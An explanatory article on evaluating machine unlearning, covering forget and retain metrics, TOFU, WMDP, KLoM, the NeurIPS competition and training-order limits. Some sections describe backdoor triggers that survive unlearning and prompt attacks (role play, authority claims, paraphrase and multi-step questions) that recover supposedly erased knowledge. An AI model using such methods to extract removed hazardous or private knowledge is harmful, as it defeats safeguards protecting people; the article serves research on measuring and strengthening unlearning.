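# Evaluating machine unlearning: the whole erasure run, residual knowledge and surviving backdoors

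## What machine unlearning is and how it is usually scored

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it, because the record has already affected the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Retraining from scratch without the record is sure to remove its influence, but for a modern deep-learning model this can take several weeks and cost millions of dollars.

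Researchers have looked for two kinds of method that need less computation than full retraining. Exact methods organise the first training run so that a later deletion needs only partial retraining, with the same result as full retraining. Approximate methods adjust the finished model's weights directly and accept some difference from the retrained result. Nearly all unlearning of large language models is approximate. It mostly comes without a proof that the data's influence is gone, so someone has to test whether any remains.

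### Why people unlearn

The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have an organisation erase their data, and California has a similar law. For this purpose, unlearning succeeds if nobody can tell the unlearned model from one that was never trained on the data. Too much forgetting can defeat that goal. If a model performs far worse on one person's records than on comparable records it was never trained on, the gap hints that the person's records were once in the training data.

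Removing hazardous knowledge requires a different standard. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted language models to lose knowledge that could help someone develop biological or cyber weapons, so thoroughly that a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's trained refusals) could not extract it. A developer with this aim would be happy for the model's accuracy on questions about that knowledge to fall to the level of guessing. The concerns are that the hazardous knowledge remains in the model, or that useful knowledge of biology was removed with it.

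The third motive is to repair a model when some of its training data turns out to be wrong or somebody has tampered with it ("poisoned" it). In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), Kurmanji and colleagues put all the mislabelled images from a training set into the set to be forgotten, and counted unlearning as successful if the model stopped confusing the two classes that the bad labels had mixed up. For biased or outdated data, they aimed for the highest possible error on the forgotten examples without harming performance on other data. A repaired model should disagree with the bad labels and ideally give the right answer instead, so a model could count as successfully repaired but still fail a test for deletion.

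### The data sets and the models

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 18 methods on image classifiers, uses the standard terms. The *forget set* is the part of the training data whose influence must be removed, and the *retain set* is the rest. The *original model* was trained on both. An unlearning method turns it into the *unlearned model*, which is compared with the *retrained model*, trained from scratch on the retain set alone. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the forget set was a random tenth of the training images (4,250), and the retain set was the other 38,250.

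For language models, the forget set may be a body of text or a list of questions about the knowledge in that text, and a method may train on the text while the evaluator scores it on the questions. Retraining a language model from scratch without the forget set is usually impractical. Researchers therefore often add the data themselves in a short extra round of training (fine-tuning) and make the comparison model by repeating that round without the forget set. Researchers disagree about whether a retrained model is the right standard, partly because two models retrained with different random seeds can behave differently on the forget set.

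### How the methods change the weights

Most methods can be written as one objective, which the unlearning run tries to make as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss is low when the model has lost the forget set, and the retain loss is low when the model still performs as before on the retain set. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes damage to that performance. With $\alpha = 0$, training minimizes only the forget loss. With a larger $\alpha$, the model tends to keep more and forget less, or forget more slowly. The same value of $\alpha$ can have different effects in two methods, since one may measure its losses in log-probabilities and another in distances between internal activations.

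*Gradient ascent* is the crudest option. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more probable, and gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. The objective has no stopping point, because a prediction loss can grow without limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the model's performance on everything else quickly dropped to zero, after which the model produced gibberish.

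*Gradient difference* raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave the two terms equal weight and drew one random retained example for each forget example, so that the amount of computation depended only on the size of the forget set.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) is the proposal of Zhang and colleagues for taming gradient ascent. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss is the average over the forget set of

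$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r = 1$ and the multiplier is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. As the answer becomes improbable, $r$ and the multiplier both go to zero, and examples that the model has already lost stop pushing on the weights. When $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. In practice people often add a retain loss to it.

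*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), from Li and colleagues, updates only three layers of the model. It trains them so that, at one chosen layer, hazardous text produces large activations along a randomly chosen direction. These activations are hard for later layers to use. The retain term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

*SCRUB* trains a copy of the model (the student) to match the original (the teacher) and predict correctly on the retain set, and to diverge from the teacher on the forget set. If left to run, this training drives the error on the forget set as high as it will go, which suits repair but not privacy. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a variant for privacy. It stores a copy of the model after every epoch (one pass through the data), measures the final model's error on a validation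 set that resembles the forget set, and rewinds to the copy whose forget-set error is closest to that figure.

*Fine-tuning on retained data* continues training the original model on the retain set for some epochs, with no forget term, in the hope that the model will forget the rest. Cadet and colleagues found it a reliable baseline for image classifiers once they had tuned its settings, while gradient ascent did consistently poorly.

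### The usual scores

All the scores below are end-point metrics: the evaluator takes them once, on the model at which the run stopped.

For classifiers, the three basic measures are forget accuracy, retain accuracy and test accuracy, which are the shares of correct answers on the forget set, the retain set and new examples. Cadet and colleagues divide each by the retrained model's accuracy on the same set, so the ideal score is 1. This avoids treating the lowest forget accuracy as the best forgetting. For example, a model retrained without certain photographs of cats has still seen other cats, so it may well label 90 per cent of the forgotten photographs correctly. An unlearned model that also labels 90 per cent correctly scores 1, while one that labels 45 per cent correctly scores 0.5. Falling below the retrained model's forget accuracy is called *overshoot*.

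*Membership inference* tests privacy more directly. The evaluator collects the model's losses on the forget set and on an equal number of examples that the model never trained on, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier is right only half of the time, it is doing no better than guessing, and the forget set looks like unseen data. Accuracy near 100 per cent means that the forget set still stands out, whether its losses are higher or lower than those on unseen data. This simple test looks for one overall difference between the groups. A stronger attack, U-LiRA, tests each example separately but needs many extra models, so Cadet and colleagues ran it only on the methods that had passed the simple test.

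Language models need other tests because a correct answer can be phrased in many ways and a model can decline to answer a question it could answer. Maini and colleagues built TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) for this purpose, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4, so a model can't have learned about them in earlier training. The model first learns about all 200 through fine-tuning, then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.

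TOFU has two headline scores, *model utility* and *forget quality*. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which come from applying three measures to each of three sets of questions. The measures are the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and a truth ratio. The sets cover the retained authors, real authors and facts about the world. A single very low number pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

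Forget quality takes more explaining. It starts from the truth ratio of each forget-set question, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of the wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the paraphrased right answer}}$$

with the probabilities adjusted for the length of the answer. Take an invented novelist whose genre is historical fiction. If the model finds "romance" much less likely than "historical fiction", $R$ is well below 1. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning can inflate the probability of one exact wording. A model that merely avoids the wording it trained on may still prefer the right answer in other words.

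The evaluator computes $R$ for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with a model fine-tuned only on the retained authors, which is TOFU's stand-in for the retrained model. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of values and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. If it is above 0.05, the customary threshold, the test does not detect a difference between the two models. When Maini and colleagues compared the stand-in with a model trained on the full dataset, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, a clear difference.

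A test that finds no difference does not prove that there is none. The smallest forget set has only 40 questions, and a test on 40 numbers can miss differences that a test on 400 would detect. Still, none of the four baseline methods in the TOFU paper, which include gradient ascent and gradient difference, reached a forget quality above 0.05 on the smallest set, even after ten epochs of unlearning. Some did on the larger sets, but the models that reached high forget quality had become unusable.

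Forget quality also falls when a model forgets too much, because the distributions then differ again in the opposite direction. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) found a large overshoot in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software framework for unlearning methods and benchmarks. On their scale of forgetting, from 0 to 1, the comparison model that was never trained on the forget set scored 0.31 and gradient difference scored 0.97. Gradient difference's privacy score, which they based on membership inference, was 0.003.

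The same researchers tested whether such metrics detect knowledge. They trained 30 models with the TOFU forget-set knowledge and 30 without it, then measured how well each metric separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The truth ratio, calculated with a slightly different formula, scored 0.95, and plain word overlap with the right answer scored 0.79. The truth ratio did well, but this test is easier than detecting a model trained to give answers that conceal its knowledge.

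For hazardous knowledge the usual benchmark is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy: 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Its authors left out the most dangerous material and chose questions close to it, on the reasoning that a model which fails on the neighbouring knowledge probably lacks the dangerous part too. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Beside it stands MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, as a check on what the model has kept. No retrained model enters the comparison. Li and colleagues reported these accuracies, in per cent, for two open models:

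| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 |

RMU lowers both models' accuracy on the forgotten material most of the way to chance, and lowers their MMLU scores by one or two points. That average somewhat understates the damage, because accuracy fell steeply on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects nearest to the forgotten material. Some of the lost knowledge was introductory material that nobody had meant to remove.

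### Backdoors

Poisoned data can leave a *backdoor* in a model, and none of these scores is designed to detect it. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or phrase, called the *trigger*. The model behaves normally on all other inputs.

*Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), describes an image example from work by Sommer and colleagues. People who contribute photographs to a training set alter a few randomly chosen pixels in them and attach a false label. A classifier trained on these photographs learns to give the false label whenever a picture contains the altered pixels. After asking for deletion, the contributors can show the model some marked pictures to see whether it still gives the false label. An attacker can use the same mechanism to make a classifier fail when the attacker chooses.

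Suppose a text model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and its training data included reviews with one odd phrase, all marked favourable. The model may sort ordinary reviews correctly but label a scathing one favourable because it contains the phrase. The *attack success rate* is the share of test attempts that produce the unwanted result, which for a backdoor means the share of triggered inputs that do so. If 1,000 scathing reviews contain the phrase and the model labels 950 of them favourable, the rate is 95 per cent. An evaluator also needs the rate for the same reviews without the phrase, since any classifier mislabels a few.

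### What a single score at the end leaves out

An end-point metric measures only the model that exists when unlearning stops, but forget quality and utility can change sharply during the run. In the TOFU experiments with gradient difference, utility fell sharply while forget quality rose, then slowly recovered as forget quality declined. Zhang and colleagues found that forget quality under gradient ascent improved very briefly and then fell. Stopping a little earlier or later would have given the same method a different score.

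The usual scores also don't show whether knowledge remains in the weights. A model that scores 25 per cent on WMDP may have lost the knowledge, or may still hold it in a form that multiple-choice questions no longer bring out. RMU edits only three layers, and its developers acknowledged that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. There is now evidence that knowledge has survived in models with good unlearning scores.

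A backdoor can also survive unlearning without changing any of these scores. Forget, retain and test questions do not normally contain the trigger, so models with and without a working backdoor can score identically on all of them.

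## Choosing the model to compare against

Accuracy on the forget set, the data to be deleted, cannot show on its own whether a model has forgotten too little or too much. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces, and supposes that some of those people ask the developer to delete their data. The original model was right on 99 per cent of its training photographs. A model retrained without the deleted photographs still put 85.6 per cent of them in the right age group, because it had learned from other faces. Unlearning should therefore lower accuracy on the forget set by about 13 points, no more and no less.

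The right amount of forgetting also differs from one example to the next. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the problem of missing targets. The loss on a forgotten photograph should rise only to the value it would have under a retrained model. That rise may be large for an unusual photograph and almost zero for one with very similar ones in the retain set. The developer doesn't know these values, and different examples reach them at different times, so no single stopping point suits the whole forget set.

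Language models raise the same difficulty. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that a retrained model may still give partly correct answers about the forget set. A model that refuses every question overlaps less with the correct answers, so it scores better on that measure even though it behaves quite unlike the retrained model.

### The formal standard

Retraining has no single result. The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, so repeated runs produce a distribution of models, and the formal standard compares distributions. Write $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the full training data, $F$ for the forget set and $U$ for the unlearning method. Unlearning is *exact* if $U(A(D), F)$ has the same distribution as $A(D \setminus F)$, the models trained without the forget set. It is *(ε, δ)-approximate* if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

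$$\Pr[U(A(D),F) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),F) \in S] + \delta$$

For any property a model might have, such as labelling one particular photograph correctly, the share of unlearned models with that property can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the share of retrained models with it, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The same limit holds with the two groups swapped. If 40 per cent of retrained models have the property, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, then between 35.3 and 45.2 per cent of unlearned models must have it. Unlearning is exact when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero.

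The inequalities come from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi used them for unlearning in *Descent-to-Delete* (2020), which deals with convex models, where any local minimum of the training loss is also a global minimum. Gradient descent brings the weights close to the best solution for the remaining data, and random noise then hides the small remaining difference.

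Large neural networks don't have this shape. According to Georgiev and colleagues, unlearning methods with proofs for these networks tend to lose a lot of accuracy or require changes to the original training. It is also impractical to compare two distributions over billions of weights, so evaluators compare outputs. This is a weaker check, because two models can give matching outputs even when probes find different information in their internal layers.

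Evaluators also have some freedom in choosing the reference model. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) requires only closeness to "a suitable retraining procedure" on the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues go further and would accept any distribution of useful models that does not depend on the forget set, including models from a different training recipe.

### Comparing margins with KLoM

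KLoM, the *KL divergence of margins*, is Georgiev and colleagues' way of making the standard measurable for classifiers. The margin is the amount by which a model's score for the correct class exceeds its scores for the other classes. The evaluator trains 100 models without the forget set, trains another 100 on everything, and runs the unlearning method on each of the second group. For any one example this gives 100 margins from retrained models and 100 from unlearned models. The evaluator sorts each group into 20 bins and calculates

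$$\text{KLoM} = \sum_b p_b \log \frac{p_b}{q_b}$$

where $p_b$ is the share of retrained models in bin $b$ and $q_b$ is the share of unlearned models. Identical histograms give zero. A bin that is empty in only one histogram gets a share of 0.00001 there, to avoid dividing by zero, and this limits the score to about 12.

Here is an invented example for one forgotten photograph and two unlearning methods. Bins that no model falls into are left out.

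| Margin | Retrained models | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 to −90 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| −10 to 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 to 10 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 to 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 |

For method A the sum is 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.3) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33. Its models still classify the photograph with somewhat too much confidence. Method B scores about 10.6 because it has pushed every margin far below those of the retrained models. The score measures the size of the difference but not its direction, so the histograms are needed to tell whether a middling value means too little forgetting or overshoot.

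U-LiRA, the stronger membership-inference attack, can miss failures like Method B's. It checks whether forgotten examples look like unseen ones, and a ruined classifier gives similar outputs for both. Georgiev and colleagues got a nearly perfect U-LiRA result for gradient ascent by raising the learning rate until accuracy on unseen images had dropped by 20 per cent. KLoM detects this failure because it compares the unlearned models with working ones. They calculated it on forget, retain and validation examples and looked at both the average and the worst 5 per cent of each. By this measure, earlier gradient-based methods often did worse overall than leaving the original model alone.

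### How the NeurIPS competition scored forgetting

The first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ran from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. Teams had to make the age classifier described above unlearn a forget set of about 2 per cent of the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues had to reduce the formal standard to one number per entry.

They started from a consequence of the definition. If ε and δ are small, no test can reliably tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that a test mistakes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. The test's errors then give an estimate of ε:

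$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

With δ close to zero, a test whose false positive and false negative rates are both 40 per cent gives log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If both rates fall to 20 per cent, the result rises to log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. The two groups are then easier to tell apart, so the unlearning is worse.

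For each forgotten photograph, the organisers collected the confidence in the correct age group from 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models. They tried many cut-off values for separating the two groups and kept the largest ε. Each increase of 0.5 in ε halved the points for that photograph, so the test with 20 per cent errors would give a quarter as many points as the other. The forgetting score is the average over all photographs. The organisers multiplied it by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's on the retain set, and by the same ratio on the test set. The entry with the best forgetting score had pruned 99 per cent of the weights, and this adjustment lowered its score more than any other entry's.

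Several leading entries beat the established methods, but their developers had been tuning against this score. For evaluators, the more useful finding is that methods with similar gaps in forget accuracy between unlearned and retrained models had very different forgetting scores. The ε estimates come from one- and two-threshold tests on a single output, so a stronger test might separate models that these could not.

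To save computation, the organisers ran each entry 512 times from a single original model and reused one set of 512 retrained models. The most rigorous version of their evaluation uses new models for each of 20 repeated estimates. At 1,024 models of each kind per estimate, it needs 20,480 original and 20,480 retrained models, all for one small image classifier. Versions that used less computation mostly ranked the methods the same way, though the competition's version underrated one of the leading entries. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation requiring far more computation than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning, unless one evaluation is enough to trust a method on many later forget sets.

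### The order of training

Even if someone had the compute to produce all those retrained models, some unlearning methods may be unable to match them. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) consider *local* methods, which use only gradients calculated on the forget set. Modern language models learn in stages, such as general text, then instructions, then refusals. Two models that went through the same stages in different orders have different weights, and a local method has no information about the order. Yu and colleagues ask whether such a method can still bring both models to the same retrained target.

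Their proof concerns linear regression with more weights than data points. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the two models' weights after $t$ steps of gradient ascent on the forget set. When one update is subtracted from the other, the forget-set labels cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X\right)\Delta_{t-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $X$ holds the $k$ forget-set inputs and $\eta$ is the step size. Every step stretches the part of the difference that lies in the directions of the forget set, and leaves the rest as it was. If the stretch were 10 per cent a step, a small initial difference would be 117 times larger after 50 steps. The models' predictions drift apart exponentially, so at most one model can stay close to the target.

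The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because gradient ascent on a squared loss diverges from any target if it runs long enough, whatever the training order. One could also object that each training order has its own retrained counterpart, so the two models need not share a target.

The experiments address both points fairly well. Yu and colleagues took five Llama and Qwen language models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters and trained each in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's fictional authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages kept their order, so retraining without the refusals follows the same recipe in all four cases. They then ran one epoch of unlearning on each model with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops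 the comparison with the original model.

The outcomes diverged within a few unlearning steps. Under gradient ascent, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average log-probability for refusal phrases fell by 14.9 when the refusals had come first in training and by 2.9 when they had come last. For the two largest models, the change in accuracy on a mathematics test differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders. Some pairs of models diverged even though their predictions had been nearly identical before unlearning began.

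Unlearning was usually slowest when the model had learned the forget set last. Yu and colleagues call this the *recency effect*. It appears in 13 of their 15 combinations of model and method, and both exceptions are Qwen models under SimNPO. When the largest Qwen model had learned the refusals last, gradient ascent made them more probable.

Training order also affected how far forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment with 40 prompts, Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of the same unwanted answer, along with a refusal, and then unlearned one wording. Under four of the six training orders, only that wording became less likely. Under the other two, where the model had learned the target wording first, both wordings became less likely. This experiment used one model and a tiny data set, and most of the larger runs used a single random seed, so the general pattern is more reliable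 than any one number.

The argument does not cover methods that use the retain set, such as gradient difference, RMU and SCRUB. It also does not cover methods that prepare for deletion during the original training, or certified methods that make stronger assumptions about access to the model or data. These methods may also depend on training order, but Yu and colleagues did not test them.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) shows a related limit. It constructs several data sets that share a forget set. Training on each full data set produces nearly the same model, but retraining without the forget set produces very different ones. A method given only the trained model and the forget set cannot determine which retrained model to approximate, so in general it cannot achieve both a small ε and a useful model.

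### When nobody can afford to retrain

A single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). Evaluators of language models therefore need a substitute for the retrained model.

*Chance accuracy*, which is 25 per cent on WMDP, is the easiest baseline to obtain. It is a poor estimate of how a model trained without the hazardous data would behave, because such a model could still work out some answers from ordinary biology or chemistry. Yoon and colleagues would say that WMDP measures suppression of a capability, and would reserve the word "unlearning" for tasks with a defined forget set and a retrained reference model.

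A *model trained on filtered data* comes much closer to the formal standard. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, built such models at Anthropic as a safety measure. They used a classifier to score every training document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed documents that scored above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. The filtered model answered 30.8 per cent of WMDP questions correctly, against 33.7 per cent for a matching model trained without the filter. This is still well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, so an unlearned copy of the unfiltered model that scored at chance would have fallen below this reference.

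It is unclear how much of the remaining 5.8 points came from general knowledge, because the filter may have missed harmful documents. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on synthetic documents, and the one that did best there made the filter slightly worse when they added it as a second check on real data. The reference model also depends on the filter's threshold. The approach requires a full training run, so it is realistic mainly for smaller models. The gap of 2.9 points here also leaves little room to rank unlearning methods.

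*Invented facts*, as in TOFU, remove the uncertainty about what the model has already read, and the reference model needs only a short round of fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues point out that some later studies have used TOFU without this reference model and counted any failure to reproduce the answers as forgetting. Omitting the reference model gives up the benchmark's main advantage.

TOFU's weakness is that its invented authors are unusually self-contained. The model learns about each one from 20 questions and answers, whereas real knowledge may be scattered over thousands of documents and tied to many other facts. TOFU also tests the removal of what the model learned last. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, local methods usually removed such knowledge most slowly, so the speed or depth of forgetting measured on TOFU may not carry over to knowledge learned early in training.

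## Choosing the questions that measure forgetting and retention

A reference model shows what score an unlearned model should get, but only on the questions the evaluator asks. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that a model should forget a short list of facts but keep everything else it knows, which nobody can list. People can also ask about each fact on the short list in countless ways. The forgetting and retention scores therefore both rest on a sample of questions, and a different sample can change which method looks best.

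### Picking a letter and writing an answer

On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, the evaluator takes whichever letter from A to D the model scores highest as the model's answer, so the model never has to write anything. To examine what this leaves out, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, with biosecurity text as the forget set. They then scored both the model's letter choices and the text it generated.

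The model chose the right letter 28 per cent of the time after NPO and 27 per cent after RMU. The two methods look equally good by this measure, but they changed the model in different ways. NPO pushed the scores of all four letters close to zero and gave much higher scores to meaningless fragments of text. RMU kept the letters' scores in roughly their usual range but changed their order. When asked to write an answer to a sample question, the NPO model repeated one fragment, and the RMU model wrote English words unrelated to the question.

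Fan and colleagues scored written answers with another model that judges whether one statement follows from another. Their *entailment score* is the share of questions on which the correct answer follows from what the unlearned model wrote. Models with the same multiple-choice accuracy could have very different entailment scores. However, the prompt still lists the four options and gives two examples of how to write out a choice, so the model only has to recognise and copy the right one. Gibberish also gets a perfect forgetting score, because no correct answer follows from it.

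The question format matters even more for methods that train a model to refuse. These methods looked weak on the multiple-choice test, perhaps because a model that has learned to write "I don't know" can still rank the four letters correctly. Their results on written answers varied widely, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a refusal to its old answer, did best among them. A model that picks the wrong letter may also still retain the knowledge. Inc. Russia describes an Anthropic study in which 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones on most questions whose answers they had once learned.

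### Other routes to the same fact

Rewording a question is the simplest way to check whether forgetting extends beyond the exact training prompts. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrases raised the evaluation scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

To address this problem, Peleg and colleagues built a question set called SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events). It covers four real topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, with three types of question for each fact. For the fact that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, a *direct* question names the shuttle and asks for the time. A *reverse* question gives the time and asks which shuttle it was. An *indirect* question asks how many seconds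 into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, so the model must first identify the disaster.

Every question comes in ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions, which makes 45 attempts per fact. If any attempt draws out the fact, the model has retained it. One language model wrote the training versions and another wrote the test versions, so that an unlearning method couldn't do well by learning one writing style.

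The results below are for the Challenger topic and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The methods used a simpler training set with only direct forget questions, modelled on an earlier benchmark. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem, and JensUn trains the model to refuse. JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own extension of JensUn. The figures are the percentage of the 25 facts that each model retained.

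| Method | Direct questions | Direct or indirect | Any form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 96 |

On direct questions, RMU seemed to have removed 24 of the 25 facts and looked better than NPO and PDU. But indirect questions recovered 20 of the facts, and reverse questions recovered all 25. RMU ranked last across all question forms.

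The indirect result is stronger evidence than the reverse one. All the reverse questions on a topic have the same answer, and the model is supposed to retain the fact that a shuttle called Challenger existed. With 15 versions of each question, it may sometimes guess the name correctly. The number of seconds is much harder to guess.

SUITE uses facts and questions written in advance with the help of commercial models. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts the facts from the model that is about to undergo unlearning. The method starts with a name such as Stephen King, asks the original model about that person, and breaks the reply into short statements, such as "King wrote *The Shining*" and "King lives in Maine". It then asks about the new names in those statements. To stop the search from growing without limit, it expands fewer names at each step. If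 the first round gives $b_0$ names, step $i$ expands $b_0\alpha^i$ names, with $\alpha$ below 1. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the graph for each person had an average of about 58 names and concepts after one step and 141 after three.

Each question follows a path through this graph. A one-step path gives "Who wrote *The Shining*?", and a two-step path gives a question about the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. Shah and colleagues ask an unlearned model only questions that the original model could answer, because a model may fail a long question through poor reasoning rather than forgetting.

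In one study, multi-step questions exposed knowledge that single-step questions had missed. The study's explanation, based on the model's internal activations, is that direct questions mostly follow one dominant route through the network, which unlearning tends to disrupt, while multi-step questions often take other routes that stay intact. This fits RMU's result on SUITE, although the two studies used different methods and facts.

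### Asking more than once

Most evaluations take one answer per question, usually the one the model finds most probable. A deployed model often picks its words partly at random, and a user can ask again. If a model gives the forgotten answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it appears at least once in $k$ independent answers is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.05$ and 16 answers, this comes to 56 per cent. But the result for a whole set of questions with an average leak rate of 5 per cent depends on how the leaks are spread. If every question leaks 5 per cent of the time, 16 tries will bring out more than half of the forgotten answers, whereas if one question in 20 always leaks and the rest never do, they will bring out the same 5 per cent as a single try.

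Repeated sampling also rewards guessing. A model that doesn't know the answer and picks at random among ten plausible ones has an 81 per cent chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. The reference model therefore needs the same number of tries, including when an evaluator counts a fact as known after one success in 45 differently worded attempts.

### Prompts designed to recover answers

A determined user won't stick to neutral questions. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested this case on TOFU's invented authors, using the same small Llama model. It first compared six methods by their ordinary scores. Four of them change the model's weights: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which makes the old answers less likely while teaching plausible alternatives. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, add material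 to the prompt instead. These prompt-based methods did poorly, with forget quality of 0.27 and 0.41 when there were two authors to forget, and below 0.01 when there were 20. SPUL had looked much steadier on the accuracy measure from its own paper, which changed by less than five points.

Gupta and colleagues then attacked the four weight-changing methods on the smallest forget set, which covers two authors and has 40 questions. A second language model, which had never trained on those two authors, wrote prompts in eight styles, including role play, claims of authority and hypothetical framings. When a prompt failed, this model revised it and tried again. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

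| Method | Forget quality | Leaks, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

Gupta and colleagues report a leak rate of 87.5 per cent for the "unprotected base model", presumably the fine-tuned model before unlearning. SimNPO achieved nearly perfect forget quality but reduced the leak rate by only 13 points.

This is good evidence that forget quality and resistance to recovery are different things, but the leak rates are uncertain. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with its decision on seven. Two of the disagreements were wrong answers that had counted as leaks. In one, the model had invented occupations for an author's parents, and the judge gave it 0.739, perhaps because its sentence had the same structure as the correct answer. The third was a correct answer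 that scored 0.190, just too low to count as a leak. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate the judge's error rate.

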